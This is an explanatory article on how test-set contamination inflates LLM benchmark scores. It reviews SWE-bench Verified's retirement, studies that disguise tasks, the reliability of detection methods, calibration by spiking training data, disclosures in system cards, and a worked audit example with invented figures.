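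OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for this.

One is faulty marking. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests, for instance, require a function name that does not appear in the issue.

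To test for contamination in a benchmark, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details. All three recalled some official fixes or exact details of task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reproduced the corrected pattern for validating usernames when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 could see the official fix and could have revealed details of it, so another model checked the strongest cases for this. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which also suggests that the questioning alone did not produce the recall.

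The faulty tests gave OpenAI a rare chance to link a model's memory to its score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. If all 31 successes depended on such knowledge, they would account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. But GPT-5.2 could have learned about the parameter from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

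OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so changing to a less contaminated benchmark had not solved the marking problem.

### Disguising the projects

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a rewriting test on SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. The programs still worked the same way and contained the same bug.

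| Model | Original (%) | Issue reworded | Names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

*Tasks solved (%), from* *Schrödinger's Code Repository*.

Rewording the issue made almost no difference, so an auditor who tried only that would have found little sign of contamination. Changing the names lowered scores by 6 to 7 points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 14.4 points lower with the full set of changes, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

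New names may also make code harder to understand. In one example, a class called `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, a name that no longer describes what the class does. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

The new tasks are the right kind of control, but there are too few of them to be conclusive. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its successes when the tasks were disguised. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would have been four or five tasks, which could easily have gone undetected. The number of actions is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the new tasks, so the model had probably been relying on familiar names in the older projects. Chen and colleagues do not show whether that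 familiarity came from the benchmark or from the projects' public code.

### How reliable are tests for memorised text?

A direct test can support the evidence from a performance gap only if the test is reliable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three leading methods on 335 detection challenges involving 25 models. The methods were correct in 201 (60%).

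All three need access to the probabilities that a model assigns to text, and each depends on an assumption that benchmarks often violate:

| Method | How it works | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares signs of familiarity in the suspected text with those in unseen text of the same kind | Gives false alarms if the two sets of text differ in other ways |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Has a small model write the unseen text, then allows for visible differences from the real text | A benchmark is too small to train a good imitator |
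| CoDeC | Adds another example from the same dataset to the prompt, which usually helps on unfamiliar text but may not help on memorised text | Gives similar scores to seen and unseen parts of one dataset |

One experiment compared LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC, using 2,000 documents from each of several text collections. Each method judged 32 cases, half with text from the model's training data and half with text held out from it. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 cases and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC was right in 16 because it classified every case as contaminated. This failure to distinguish training text from held-out text matters for a benchmark such as GSM8K, where developers may legitimately train on the official training questions but not on the test questions.

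Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) had already questioned such assumptions in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*. They reviewed 50 papers on detection, identified eight categories of assumptions and tested three. They found that methods based on those three could do no better than guessing on text from a model's pre-training data.

Two tests that share an assumption support each other less than they seem to. Suppose an auditor writes new questions whose style differs slightly from the original benchmark's. If the model handles the new style less well, it will score lower on the new questions than on the originals. LLM Dataset Inference may then report contamination because the new questions look less familiar, but the same difference in style caused both results. Oren and colleagues' test of question order complements the score gap better because it does not use the new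 questions. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data remain the most reliable evidence, with statistical tests as a supplement.

### Testing models that reveal only text

Providers of commercial models often disclose little or nothing about token probabilities. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapted CoDeC to work from generated text alone. They give a model the beginning of a document and check whether the next token it generates matches the original, then repeat the test with extracts from similar documents in the prompt. The added extracts tend to correct the model's predictions on unfamiliar text, but on memorised text they more often turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

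Context changes the guess at only about 10% of positions, so checking every token would waste money. Lau and colleagues instead check 16 positions per document, chosen from sequences that the document shares with the added extracts. An audit of 100 documents takes 3,200 queries, at two queries per position.

On 11 open models with known training data, a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. The best earlier method that used only generated text achieved 73%. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so differences between older and newer text may explain part of the result. The method also scores whole datasets, not single questions. Lau and colleagues describe their results for commercial models as mainly exploratory.

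Further training can weaken signs of memorisation, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

### Calibration with known test items

Developers, unlike outsiders, can control what a model is trained on. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers add a few test questions to the training data and record how often each appears. They can then measure how strongly the trained model reacts to questions with known exposure, and use this to estimate the probability that it has memorised any other question.

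The researchers tested the idea on pairs of 8-billion-parameter models. Both models in a pair had the same ordinary training data, but one model's data also included test questions from five benchmarks, with 1 to 256 copies of each. The other model shows what the score would have been without contamination.

One way to correct a score is to ignore the questions that the model has probably memorised. This works if the leaked questions are as difficult as the rest. Suppose a model answers 56 of 70 clean questions correctly and all 30 leaked ones, for a score of 86%. Ignoring the leaked questions gives 80%. But if the leaked questions were unusually hard and the model would have solved only nine of them without the leak, its uncontaminated score would be 65%.

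Wei and colleagues therefore also estimate how the model would have done on each leaked question, using another model's results as a guide to difficulty. The corrected score is

**average over questions of [m × c + (1 − m) × y]**

Here m is the probability that the question leaked, c is the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak, and y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. A correct answer with m = 0.9 and c = 0.4 counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1. If the question almost certainly did not leak, the score stays close to y.

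Estimating m required no more than ten added examples, which could often come from another dataset or even from Wikipedia passages. Estimating c required considerably more data.

Calibration does not strengthen a weak signal, however. On MMLU, a simple measure of the probability the model assigned to each question ranked questions seen once above unseen ones only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 16 copies the figure was 72%, and with 64 or more it was 100%. The correction also leaves in place any gains that spread from leaked questions to unseen ones, which the researchers count as generalisation. So it would not remove the kind of gain that Olmo 3 made on unseen murder mysteries.

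Outsiders can't add questions to a commercial model's training data or know how often the model was trained on each one. They can calibrate behavioural indicators on open pairs of models like these, but the calibration may not transfer to a model trained differently.

### What system cards disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, includes an analysis of contamination. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of the card's chapter on capabilities, the training data contained most of the question-and-answer text from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in scientific papers.

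Anthropic compared the original questions with held-out variants, and every model scored higher on the variants. According to the summary, this is a sign that memorisation had little effect. But easier variants would hide inflated scores on the originals, so the comparison is reassuring only if the two versions are equally difficult.

According to the same summary, Anthropic chooses its method based on whether it can write variants of equal difficulty. For SWE-bench, instead of using variants, it had Claude compare each model's fix with the official one and estimate the probability that the fix was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would have. Mythos Preview kept its lead over other models however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious tasks. This supports the ranking more than the score, because memorisation that leaves no distinctive text would pass the filter.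 Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

Disclosure varies even within one company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has about four pages on decontamination, the removal of test material from training data, while the card for Claude Opus 4.6 has less than a page. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that the model's improvement on SWE-bench held after it excluded problems with signs of memorisation, but did not identify those problems.

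Developers can also report results on tests released after a model's training cutoff. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary on the card for Claude Opus 4.8, notes that the model scored 96.7% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 69.3% for its predecessor. The competition took place after the newer model's cutoff, so the published problems could not have been in its training data. Training on similar problems could still have raised its score, and the olympiad's six problems are a small sample.

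### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether contamination has inflated a model's 88% score on a public benchmark of 1,000 short mathematics questions. All the figures in this example are invented. Before testing, the auditor decides how much inflation would matter, say 3 points or more, and fixes the tests and thresholds. Otherwise the auditor could run many tests and report only the one that looked suspicious.

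The easiest check is whether the benchmark and its source material appeared only after the model's training cutoff. If they did, direct copying is very unlikely, and the audit can concentrate on practice and format. In this case, the benchmark is three years older than the model, and the developer has disclosed nothing about it.

The auditor next measures the gap between the model's scores on the original questions and on new ones. The auditor commissions 1,000 new questions of the same kind, keeps them private, and gives both sets to the model with the same prompt and enough room to finish its answers. The model scores 88% on the originals and 78% on the new questions, a gap of 10 points. The reference models' scores show that the new questions are harder, and a *ConStat*-style calculation predicts a score of 82% on the originals. The estimated inflation is therefore 88 − 82 = 6 points.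 If the prediction adds a standard error of 1.5 points to the sampling error, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. Some inflation is likely, but it may be below the 3-point threshold.

The auditor then shows the model the first 60% of every question. The model completes 200 of the public questions word for word, but only four of the new ones. A comparison model completes six of the public questions and five of the new ones. Predictable wording can't easily explain the difference between the models, so the first model has probably seen many of the public questions.

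To find out whether that exposure raised the score, the auditor compares results on the 200 recalled questions with results on the other 800. The auditor uses reference models that score about 82% overall to gauge how difficult each group is.

| Public questions | Model's correct answers | Expected from reference models | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 recalled | 196 (98%) | 160 (80%) | 36 |
| 800 others | 684 (85.5%) | 660 (82.5%) | 24 |
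| All 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 820 (82%) | 60 |

The model's advantage is 18 points on the questions it recalls and only 3 on the rest. The recalled questions account for 36 of the 60 extra correct answers, or 3.6 points of the total score. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the model has seen part of the benchmark and that this has probably inflated its score by 3 or 4 points. The other 2.4 points could come from memorised questions that the completion test missed, semantic duplicates, practice or an error in the difficulty estimate.

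Different results would have changed this verdict:

| Result | Change to the verdict |
|---|---|
| The model completes new questions as often as public ones | The completions probably reflect predictable wording and are not evidence of exposure |
| Its advantage is about 6 points on both recalled and other questions | It has seen the benchmark, but something else probably caused most of the gap |
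| The gap disappears when the model answers in its usual format | Format is the likely cause of the gap |
| It completes many public questions but shows no gap | Exposure brought no measurable benefit, or both scores are inflated |
| It shows no gap and no recall but does badly on a control benchmark | Semantic duplicates or practice may have raised both scores, unless the control's format is to blame |

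The developer could investigate the remaining 2.4 points by searching the training data for questions with the same meaning as the 800 that the model did not complete. If the developer had also added known test items during training, it could estimate how many memorised questions the completion test was likely to miss.
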